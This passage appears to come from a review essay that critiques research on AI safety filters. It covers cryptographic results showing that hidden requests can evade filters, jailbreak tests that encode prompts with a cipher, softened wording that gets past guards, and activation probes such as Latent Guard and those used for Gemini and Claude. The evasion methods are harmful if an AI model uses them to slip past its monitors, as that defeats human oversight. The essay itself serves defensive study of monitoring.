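*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) presents the same results more cautiously in some respects. The first version's title and abstract claimed that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The new version puts this argument in an appendix, along with Theorems 2 and 3, and its abstract states the difference in computing power as a condition. It also names one-way functions as a second assumption for the main theorem, because the puzzle must look random. A popular account, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), says without these conditions that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe".

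In other respects, the new version claims more. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires about as much computation as the model uses, along with access to the model's internals, and that auditors should therefore have access to the weights. Theorem 1 doesn't show that a filter needs both, because a filter with enough time to solve the puzzle could recover the hidden request from the prompt without reading the model's weights or activations.

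The conference version also adds experiments that test two text guards on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. The researchers then encoded the prompts and had the model decode them before answering. With a cipher that shifts each letter by three places, the rates rose to 88% and 92%.

These results show that text guards miss disguised requests, but a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason. Undoing a three-letter shift takes almost no computation, so the guards probably failed because their training hadn't prepared them for it. A filter could also reject anything that looks like a cipher, but that wouldn't catch the prompts in Theorem 1, which look ordinary. Even without encoding, many of the prompts got past the guards. The researchers report that 59% to 90% of outputs passed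 the guards, but that measure counts every output a guard let through, harmful or not. They didn't test a filter that reads activations.

### What the model holds in the clear

White-box filters wouldn't necessarily succeed where black-box filters fail, and Ball and colleagues don't prove that they would. But their paper gives each construction as an algorithm, so readers can check what a filter would find inside the model while it runs.

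| Theorem | What the filter may do | Main assumption | Would a copy of the weights be enough? | What the running model holds in the clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject prompts | Time-lock puzzles | No | The decrypted request and whether it is on the harmful list |
| 2 | Reject prompts | One-way functions, with a shared secret key | Yes, if the key is readable | The same as in Theorem 1 |
| 3 | Reject prompts | Public-key encryption | Yes, if the private key is readable | The same as in Theorem 1 |
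| 4 | Reject outputs | Time-lock puzzles | No | The content it is about to hide, but no verdict on it |
| 5 | Reject or rewrite prompts | A robust watermark, with a shared secret key | Yes, if the key is readable | Whether the prompt has the watermark |

In Theorem 1, the model decrypts the request, checks whether it is on the stored list, and if so answers it as if the user had asked openly. A filter can determine whether the hidden request is harmful by reading the one-bit result of this check. The list is a set of labelled examples, so the model contains both a sufficient statistic and supervision.

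The weights alone would not help a fast filter. The model in Theorem 1 has no secret key, and the theorem already covers filters whose designers know exactly how the model works. Such a filter would still have to do the $t$ squarings itself. Activations help because the model has already done the squarings, so the filter only has to read the result. Ball and colleagues describe the missing access as access to "architecture and weights", which leaves out activations, the kind of access that matters most for their main theorem.

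In Theorems 2, 3 and 5, the model has a secret key. A filter that finds the key in the weights can decrypt the request, or detect the watermark, before the model starts. Even without the key, a filter could read the result of the model's own decryption or detection from the activations.

Theorem 4 gives less support to white-box filters. The model must have the harmful content before hiding it, so a filter could read that content in the activations. But the model doesn't consult the oracle or check the content against a list, so the filter would have to judge the harm itself. That may be easy for content like bomb instructions. Ball and colleagues also consider harder cases, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. In the conference version, they say that one can judge how harmful an output is only by carrying it out in the world. If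 so, a model that hasn't seen the consequences contains no judgment of harm for a white-box filter to read.

A real model of this kind also might not expose the request to a white-box filter. The proofs don't require the model to keep the decrypted text in a readable form; the algorithms are just easier to write that way. Someone who builds a model to get past filters would want to hide the request from white-box filters too, and cryptography may offer ways to do it.

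A model can also decode a harmful request and still answer it. According to Ball and colleagues, Fairoze and colleagues (2025) used an attack based on the time-lock idea against production chatbots, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 3. The chatbots' safety training didn't catch the hidden commands, but the models eventually recovered them and produced harmful answers. A probe on the activations might have done better than the models' own refusals, but it would still have needed training to recognize harm in that setting.

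Other impossibility results apply to white-box filters too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers undecidable policies, for which no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case. If any text is a possible output, every guard for such a policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. Reading activations doesn't avoid this, because an algorithm can compute them from the text.

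### A definition of harm with a secret key

Dutt and colleagues ask a broader question: can training and filtering together reduce the probability of harmful output to zero? They start from the idea that training usually changes how likely a model is to produce an output without making it impossible. They call such training support-preserving, where the support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. If $P_\theta$ is the original model and $P_{\theta'}$ the trained one, then for every prompt $x$ and output $y$

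$$P_\theta(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta'}(y \mid x) > 0$$

The first theorem follows almost directly. It states that if harmful outputs had some probability before training, they still have some afterwards. This is true but weak, because language models normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability. The theorem counts even a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10³⁰, which no user is likely to see.

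Dutt and colleagues then compare real filters with an "ideal eliminator", which removes every harmful output and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Their second theorem, on hidden features, states that if one-way functions exist, then for some models every efficient black-box filter produces an output distribution at least a fixed distance from the ideal one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

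In the proof sketch, the definition of harm depends on a pseudorandom function, whose values look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. Each output contains a bit, and the outputs that matter are harmful only if this bit matches the function's value. An efficient filter without the key can do no better than guess whether the two match.

A more familiar example is a model that writes door codes, where a code is harmful only if it opens a real door. Whether white-box access would help depends on where the information about the locks is stored. Dutt and colleagues define harm using a secret key. They mention a generator with access to a secret key when discussing earlier work, but their theorem doesn't establish where the key is stored.

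If the key is readable in the model's weights, white-box access solves the problem, because the filter can copy the key, compute the function and check every output. In the door example, the weights would contain a list of working codes, and the filter would only have to look them up.

If the key is in the weights but scrambled, the weights still determine which outputs are harmful, but an efficient filter may be unable to work out which ones. The filter may not need to if the model checks its own output against the key as it runs, because the result may appear in the activations even though the key is unreadable, much as the decrypted request does in Theorem 1 of Ball and colleagues. If whoever built the model has scrambled that result too, reading the internals may not help.

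The key may also exist only in the outside world, as when a model produces door codes and only the locks determine which ones work. The model's weights and activations contain no information about the locks beyond what is in the text, so even a white-box filter with unlimited computing power could not tell from them which codes are harmful. Ordinary filters face the same problem when harm depends on a user's authorization.

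Labelled examples wouldn't help an efficient filter in this case either, because a pseudorandom function's values on new inputs remain unpredictable even to someone who has seen many earlier ones. With unlimited computing power, a filter could find a 128-bit key from somewhat more than 128 labels by trying every possible key, but a practical filter can't do that. It would need the key itself, or someone to try each code on the door.

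### The floor for statistical-query filters

The third theorem by Dutt and colleagues concerns filters that learn only from statistical queries. Such a filter never sees individual labelled examples. It asks for approximate averages, such as the share of outputs that mention a password and are harmful. The theorem also uses the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination. With a class of VC dimension $d$ and a filter that makes $m$ queries, the claim is that for some distribution of prompts

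$$\text{average probability of harmful output} \;\ge\; c \cdot \frac{d}{m}$$

for some constant $c$. If $d$ were 100 and the filter made 10,000 queries, the floor would be 1% times that constant.

The proof sketch for this result gives the remaining error as $O(m/d)$, which inverts the stated fraction and would allow the error to grow with the number of questions. Even in the stated version, the error falls towards zero as $m$ increases, so the result can't explain a harm rate that stops falling.

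More seriously, a filter that always refuses produces no harmful output, which contradicts the stated bound. Dutt and colleagues' main proposition has the same problem, because it claims a positive floor for every filter with a limited number of queries. Ball and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the filter to accept innocent prompts. The hidden-feature theorem also avoids it, because a filter that always refuses is very far from the ideal eliminator.

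None of these theorems covers a filter that reads activations. The proposition allows samples, output probabilities and statistical queries, all ways of examining a model's output. Yet the abstract lists white-box access among the settings the researchers analyze.

### A plateau in the harm rate

Dutt and colleagues let each filter query the model 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt. The black-box filter collected that many responses and chose the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. With a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the share of harmful outputs fell from 31% with 1 query to 18% with 16 and 15% with 64. Other models and filters followed a similar pattern. The researchers interpret the flattening as a "harm floor" that stronger filtering does not remove.

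But filters that can recognize harm reliably would not produce such a floor under simple assumptions. Suppose each response to a prompt is harmful with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and a perfect detector chooses among $q$ responses. It fails only if all of them are harmful:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 0.3^q$$

This is 0.0081 at $q = 4$ and about four in a billion at $q = 16$. Real prompts vary, and for some of them almost every response may be harmful, so a filter would still fail if it had to choose one, but not if it could refuse. Weak scoring and the rule that the filter must choose a response therefore explain the plateau better than a general limit on filtering does.

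It can't be an example of cryptographic hardness either. Dutt and colleagues decided which outputs were harmful with a fixed rule based on keywords and refusal phrases, and any text filter could apply the same rule in a fraction of a second. A filter that used this rule as its risk score would be a perfect detector by the paper's measure. The researchers acknowledge that they used no human evaluation, and they describe the floors as evidence of remaining risk in these tests rather than definitive lower bounds.

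The comparison between black-box and white-box filters is no more informative, because the "white-box-inspired" filter reads no activations. Its harm rate was two to four percentage points higher than the black-box filter's in all nine reported comparisons, across three models and three budgets. The gap was already two or three points at a budget of 1, where a filter has only one response to choose from, so much of the difference may be noise.

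### Exposing what stays the same

Dutt and colleagues suggest that models could expose "harm-relevant invariants" more directly to safety filters. They don't define the term, but an invariant is something that stays the same when other things change. A user might ask how to steal a tiger in plain words, as dialogue for a thriller, or in a cipher, and a text guard might catch only the plain request. If some combination of activations had the same value for all three requests, and a different value for questions about how zoos prevent theft, a filter could use it to catch all three.

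The constructed model in Theorem 1 of Ball and colleagues has such an invariant. An attacker can hide the same request in any number of gardening messages, and the model recovers the same decrypted text from all of them, because Ball and colleagues designed it to and because it can't answer the request without decrypting it first. An ordinary model also has to work out what a disguised request means before it can give a useful answer. But it doesn't have to work out whether the answer would be harmful, so the invariant that a filter can rely on may be the request itself, and the filter would still have to judge whether answering it would be harmful.

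## The view that the model has already done the filter's work

People who build probes usually make a more practical argument than the cryptographic one. A large model has to interpret a request before it can answer, including any slang, role-play or code. A text guard repeats that processing, often with a smaller model that is worse at interpreting the request. A probe uses the results the large model has already computed.

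On this view, the large model has already turned the information in the text into a form that a weighted sum, such as a linear probe, can use to detect harm.

### What a second reading costs

A linear probe on 5,000 activations does one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 10⁴ operations per token. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, or 1.6 million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also puts the difference at six orders of magnitude. A probe that reads every layer still needs far less compute than a guard model. Cunningham and colleagues count 46 layers of 4,096 activations for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, or about 377,000 operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter guard model needs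 8 billion.

How much money this saves depends on the size of the protected model. If the 8-billion-parameter guard reads every token once, it doubles the computation for a model of its own size but adds only about 11% for a 70-billion-parameter model. A separate guard also takes time, because it has to read the text itself and may be on another server. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports that its probes ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

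A probe also benefits from more computation than a small guard performs. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. By that layer, the model has done roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, about three times what an 8-billion-parameter guard does in total. But developers train the larger model to write good responses and a guard only to judge harm, so the amount of computation doesn't determine which makes harm easier to detect.

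To test whether the activations matter, researchers could give a text classifier the same amount of compute as the probe. With 10⁴ operations per token, it could look up a learned weight for each word and run a small network on the result, but it couldn't run a language model. If such a classifier did as well as the probe, nobody would need the activations. The studies in this section mainly compare their probes with language models instead, so they can show that a probe uses less compute than a guard, but not that its performance depends on the activations.

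### A harm score from average activations

A probe can correct a model's mistakes only if the model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the two at different token positions. When they removed the markers that follow the request, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, Llama 2's from 100% to 85%, and Qwen2's from 98% to 81%. Much of the decision to refuse therefore depends on tokens that come after the request.

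Jailbreaks affect the refusal signal and the harm signal differently. Random-looking suffixes and role-play templates generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harm signal at the last token of the request still marked some of these prompts as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes shifted the harm signal so that it marked the request as harmless. A filter that reads the harm signal should therefore catch some, but not all, of the requests that the model wrongly accepts.

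Zhao and colleagues built such a filter and called it Latent Guard. They run the protected model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and record the activations at the last token of each request. At every layer $\ell$, they average the harmful examples to get $\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}}$ and the harmless ones to get $\mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}$. A new request with activations $h_\ell$ then gets the score

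$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harm}}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The filter flags the request if the score is positive. Suppose a model has two layers. At one, the request has a cosine of 0.80 with the harmful average and 0.60 with the harmless one, and at the other the cosines are 0.50 and 0.56. The differences are 0.20 and −0.06, so the score is 0.07 and the filter flags the request.

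The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on prompts that the protected models had mishandled. Latent Guard caught 42%, 65% and 75% of persuasively reworded harmful prompts on the three models, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0%, 7% and 18%. Latent Guard also did better on harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Llama Guard 3 did better in three of the 15 comparisons, most clearly on jailbreak templates for Qwen2, where it caught 91% and Latent Guard caught 54%.

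These are good results for a filter built from 200 labelled prompts, especially since the test used cases the protected model had got wrong. They suggest that activations can reduce the number of labels a filter needs. But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a text classifier on the same 200 prompts, so part of the advantage may come from the choice of examples. They also set the threshold at zero rather than at a chosen false positive rate, and the only harmless prompts in the comparison were ones the models had refused. So the results don't show how often Latent Guard would flag ordinary requests.

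Latent Guard's score also barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, although the models began to accept such requests. This is an advantage over relying on the model's refusals, but not over a separate text guard, which isn't changed by fine-tuning the protected model.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* uses many more labels. Its probe is a six-layer network, with 12.6 million parameters by the paper's count, that reads Llama 3.1 8B's final layer at the last token. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. On the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark, the probe scored 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for the guard WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, it scored 82.7%, below WildGuard's 84.4% and the 89.9% of the best guard listed. It scored 99.1% on the plain requests in WildJailbreak,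 but the researchers left out the adversarial ones.

The comparison shows at most that a probe can save computation. The researchers took the guards' scores from other papers, but trained the probe separately on each benchmark's training data, so it could learn that benchmark's distinction between harmful and harmless. A small text classifier trained on the same data could have learned this too, but they didn't test one. They also conclude that safety information is "in linearly separable form", but their probe is a six-layer network, which can detect patterns that no weighted sum can, so its results can't establish this.

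### Probes against language models of several sizes

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with text models more carefully, but they were predicting whether an interaction was high-stakes rather than harmful. They call an interaction high-stakes if its text indicates that the model's output could have serious consequences. For example, a patient who asks about a dangerous symptom is making a harmless request in a high-stakes interaction.

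The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and tool use. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and they checked some of the labels by hand. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of text models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best text model found 55%.

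Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations the probe reads, was also one of the text models. When the researchers asked it directly whether a conversation was high-stakes, it achieved a higher AUROC than the probe trained only on synthetic data. The model could therefore judge the stakes better than that probe could from layer 31. Asking the model requires running it on the conversation a second time, but the question directs its computation at the stakes, which nothing does in the first run.

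The probes improved considerably with 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used, and with more examples they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text models the same extra examples, so this doesn't show that reading activations reduces the need for labels. In another test, the probes needed about as many examples as a 1-billion-parameter text model and fewer than an 8-billion-parameter one. Their advantage over the larger model may therefore come from having few weights to learn.

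There is better evidence that probes and text models make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with the least decisive probe scores to a text model and averaged the two scores. The combination beat the probe alone, even when the text model was a 1-billion-parameter Gemma that did worse than the probe. With stronger text models, the combination often performed as well as the text model alone while using a third to a half as much compute.

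Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not the same question without "emergency". A classifier that only counts words could make the same mistake. McKenzie and colleagues used such a classifier to remove training examples that were too easy, but did not include one in their main comparison, where the smallest text model has 1 billion parameters. They leave open whether access to the model's internals offers any benefit beyond using less compute.

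### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's input, not on the response. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work. Cyberattack requests are hard to filter because a request to exploit a software flaw can look much like a request to find and repair one.

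The paper's training set was small, with 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Almost all of it was short, and security experts labelled the short attack prompts. The researchers deliberately tested on different data. To test long inputs, they surrounded requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also applied published jailbreak methods to attack prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite others as stories. Other test prompts were harmless but similar to harmful ones, such as questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

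A probe gives every token a score and then has to combine the scores into one. Averaging fails on long inputs. If 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 and the other 899,980 tokens score −1, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as for a harmless input. An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. With $y_j$ for the activations at token $j$ after a small network has processed them, a basic version computes

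$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

where $v$ gives each token its score and $q$ determines its weight. This still fails if 900,000 unimportant tokens together outweigh the 20 important ones.

Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the average with the highest token score, a design they call MultiMax. This prevents the rest of the input from diluting a harmful request, but one misleading token in 900,000 can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, they compute the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and take the highest result. A harmful passage anywhere in the input can still raise the alarm, but a single odd token has less influence.

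The table shows some of the results. The weighted error combines all nine test sets, including several not shown. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Filter | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
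| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest token score | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
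| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, and the window design reduced this to 3% without long training examples. Training on long inputs worked slightly better overall but cost 22 times as much. The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the better ones. The best design at the end of the search had a weighted error of 2.53% and also relied on the highest scores in the sequence.

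The results from Kramár and colleagues support the claim that their probes are about as accurate as the larger Gemini classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also make a stronger claim, that one version of the window probe outperforms all the language models, but that version's weighted error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an appendix counts each missed attack a fifth as much, the selected window probe does better than both, with an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Part of this change arises because the researchers could adjust the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, while the prompted models only answer yes or no. The uncertainty ranges are also wide.

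That is a large reduction in computation, but the comparison doesn't show how much reading the activations helps. The probes learned from about 3,200 labelled examples, whereas the Gemini classifiers had only a written prompt. The researchers tried eight other prompts and none reduced both kinds of error, so the original prompt was probably reasonable. They didn't fine-tune a text classifier on the probes' training data, either a large one or one that needs as little computation as a probe.

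They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, which accepts requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and lets Flash decide the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of requests to Flash.

This is possible because the two make different mistakes. The window probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%, but the probe missed twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories as Flash did. The size of the improvement is less certain, because most of the uncertainty ranges overlap and the researchers plotted the cascade's performance by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it would on new data.

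### The probe's share of Anthropic's results

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as their single exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of this reduction. On a scale where Anthropic's older system uses 100 units of compute, the single exchange classifier uses 150. A cascade of two text classifiers, with newer models and more efficient software, uses 27.8, a reduction by a factor of 5.4 without a probe. Replacing the smaller text classifier with a probe lowers this to 3.5, a further reduction by a factor of 8.

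Based on the paper's other figures, nearly all of this factor of 8 seems to come from the probe. In the text-only cascade, the smaller classifier read everything and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute, lowers the total to about 6.4. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, compared with about 10% in the text-only cascade, which lowers the total further to 3.5.

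For a more direct test, the researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 from all layers. Each training conversation had a single label, but the probe had to give a verdict at every token. This is a problem because a harmful conversation often starts harmlessly. If the loss counted every token equally, it would penalise the probe for giving the opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by its score. With $\bar z_t$ for the smoothed score at token $t$, the weight is

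$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless one, a single high score gets most of the weight and incurs a large penalty. Training with neither this weighting nor the smoothing let the most attacks through, and using both let the fewest through.

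The test used about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set every classifier to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It beat the smaller of the two text classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Even the smaller text classifier used about a third as much computation as the larger one. The test therefore shows that the probe saves computation, but it doesn't compare the probe with a text classifier that uses equally little.

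Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little. The rank correlation between scores was also lower for the probe and the larger classifier than for the two text classifiers. This is better evidence than the other studies offer that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes, because the pair of text classifiers serves as a control, showing that adding just any second classifier doesn't give the same benefit.

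But the difference may come from the underlying models rather than from reading activations. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the larger text classifier is based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two models may make different mistakes whichever way a filter uses them. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by also testing a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. They trained one and used its scores as labels for the probe, but left it out of the comparison.

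It is also unclear whether the probe made the complete system safer. Paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 on the text-only cascade. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the text-only cascade's rate, attackers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also protected different models. On production traffic, the system with the probe refused 0.050% of requests and the text-only cascade refused 0.036%, so the savings in compute may have come with slightly more refusals.

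### Which layers and activations to read

Researchers disagree about where in the model to place a probe. Cunningham and colleagues got better results from all layers together than from any smaller selection they tried. Kramár and colleagues used only a layer halfway through the model and list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by testing several layers with an early probe design.

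The choice of tokens matters too. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that read only the last token consistently did badly, while the best designs used every token. The last token's final vector identifies the whole text in principle, but a simple probe may be unable to use that information. Whether one token is enough may depend on the task, since Latent Guard and *Safety Beyond the Interface* both use a single token and report good results on harmful requests.

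Most probes read the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, report that probes work better when they read what a layer adds, from either its attention step or its MLP. They found that attention outputs worked better for biological weapons and general high-stakes conversations, and MLP outputs worked better for chemical weapons.

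The improvement comes mostly from making existing information easier to use, because the probes already read the residual stream at every layer. A linear probe with that input can subtract one layer from the next to recover the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, though it can't separate them. Reading one output directly therefore adds little information, but it means the probe doesn't have to learn the subtraction, and it removes the other output, which may act as noise.

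He and colleagues also changed how the probe combines evidence. Earlier streaming probes often flagged legitimate discussions because of a few technical terms. The new probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text, so one alarming passage counts for less. Training also penalizes the probe when the scores of suspicious-looking passages in a harmless conversation vary widely. At a false positive rate of 1%, the researchers report a 35.55% gain in recall over strong streaming baselines. AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982, which removed about 31% of the remaining error. These gains come from better use of the same activations and labels. The text classifiers in their comparison are fine-tuned language models, which take far more compute to run than the probe.

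Their cipher experiment comes closest to showing that internals can give a filter new information. The researchers fine-tuned models to understand requests written in new character-level ciphers, then applied probes they had trained on the original models, without retraining them. The probes detected harmful requests with an AUROC of up to about 0.989. The fine-tuned weights contain the rule for decoding the cipher, which a text guard that has never seen the cipher lacks. An operator who controls the fine-tuning could train a text guard on the same examples, but would have to repeat this for every new cipher.

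## The view that internals mostly repeat what the text shows

Sceptics of white-box filters think that activations mostly repeat what a filter could learn from the text, and are least reliable on the requests that the model is about to answer. The probes in the previous section rely on a large model reading requests well. When the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, which sceptics think happens often, it will usually answer, and a probe on its activations may find nothing to flag.

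A filter also matters most for those requests. If the model would have refused anyway, flagging the request prevents little harm, yet most benchmarks count it as a success. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured filters separately on the requests that a model refuses and the ones it answers.

### Softer wording and the requests a model answers

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The versions have the same aim but differ in explicitness, which is how openly they state it. In one example, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbor. The direct version asks how to take money from an elderly woman without her noticing, and the blunt version demands a plan to rob an old lady and get away with it.

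Each original request served, unchanged, as the version for its own level, and a language model wrote the other two. Two human annotators checked 100 sets. One judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They usually agreed on which version was indirect, but they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The distinction between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore more reliable than the distinction between direct and blunt.

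Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer.

To check whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful, and the human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

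The test covered four text guards and three filters that read Gemma's activations: a linear probe on the request's last token, an attention probe on the whole prompt, and Karne's version of Latent Guard. Every filter had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are for the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the filter at a level where Gemma answered.

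| Filter | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

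All seven filters caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, but the gap was wider for the white-box filters than for any text guard except Llama Guard 3. The white-box filters had the three highest recalls on refused requests and three of the four lowest on answered ones. The attention probe flagged 45% of all indirect requests and Qwen3Guard 40%, but Qwen3Guard caught more of the requests Gemma answered. So the probes could detect indirect requests, but mostly the ones Gemma was going to refuse.

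Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that Latent Guard caught far more persuasively reworded requests than Llama Guard 3 did. Karne also found this, with Latent Guard catching 24% and Llama Guard 3 catching 4%. But WildGuard caught about twice as many as Latent Guard, so Latent Guard's advantage in the earlier comparison depended on the choice of text guard.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold. When Karne allowed 10% false positives, the attention probe missed 93 of the 344 requests, compared with 39 for WildGuard, 85 for Qwen3Guard and 272 for Llama Guard 3. When Karne kept the 1% limit but set the threshold using a different collection of ordinary chats, the attention probe's misses rose from 259 to 328 and WildGuard's from 177 to 258. The refused requests remained easier to catch at every threshold tested.

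The test works against the probes because Gemma's mistakes determine which requests count as answered, and a filter that reads Gemma's activations is more likely to share those mistakes than a guard built on another model. It is still the right test for an operator who has to protect Gemma, but the probes' low recall doesn't measure how well activations reveal harm in general. Karne repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-32B, for the text guards but not for the probes.

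### How the model and the probe share an error

Suppose a model has a single internal reading of harm, $m$, and refuses whenever $m$ is above some level $r$. A filter reads the same number and flags a request whenever $m$ is above $\tau$. Among harmful requests that the model answers, the filter's recall is

$$P(m > \tau \mid m \le r)$$

If the filter's threshold $\tau$ is at or above $r$, the reading at which the model starts refusing, the filter flags only requests that the model refuses. If $\tau$ is lower, the filter also flags requests with readings between $\tau$ and $r$, but it raises more false alarms.

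Real models don't refuse on the basis of one number. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, so a probe could catch some of the harmful requests that the model answers. The more closely refusal follows the model's internal representation of harm, the fewer of these requests there are to catch.

Karne measured that reading along the direction Latent Guard uses, which runs from the average activations of harmless prompts to those of harmful ones. The readings are in standard deviations from the mean, both calculated over the 10,000 ordinary prompts.

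| Version | Refused requests | Answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| Direct | +3.9 | +1.5 |
| Blunt | +4.9 | +1.5 |

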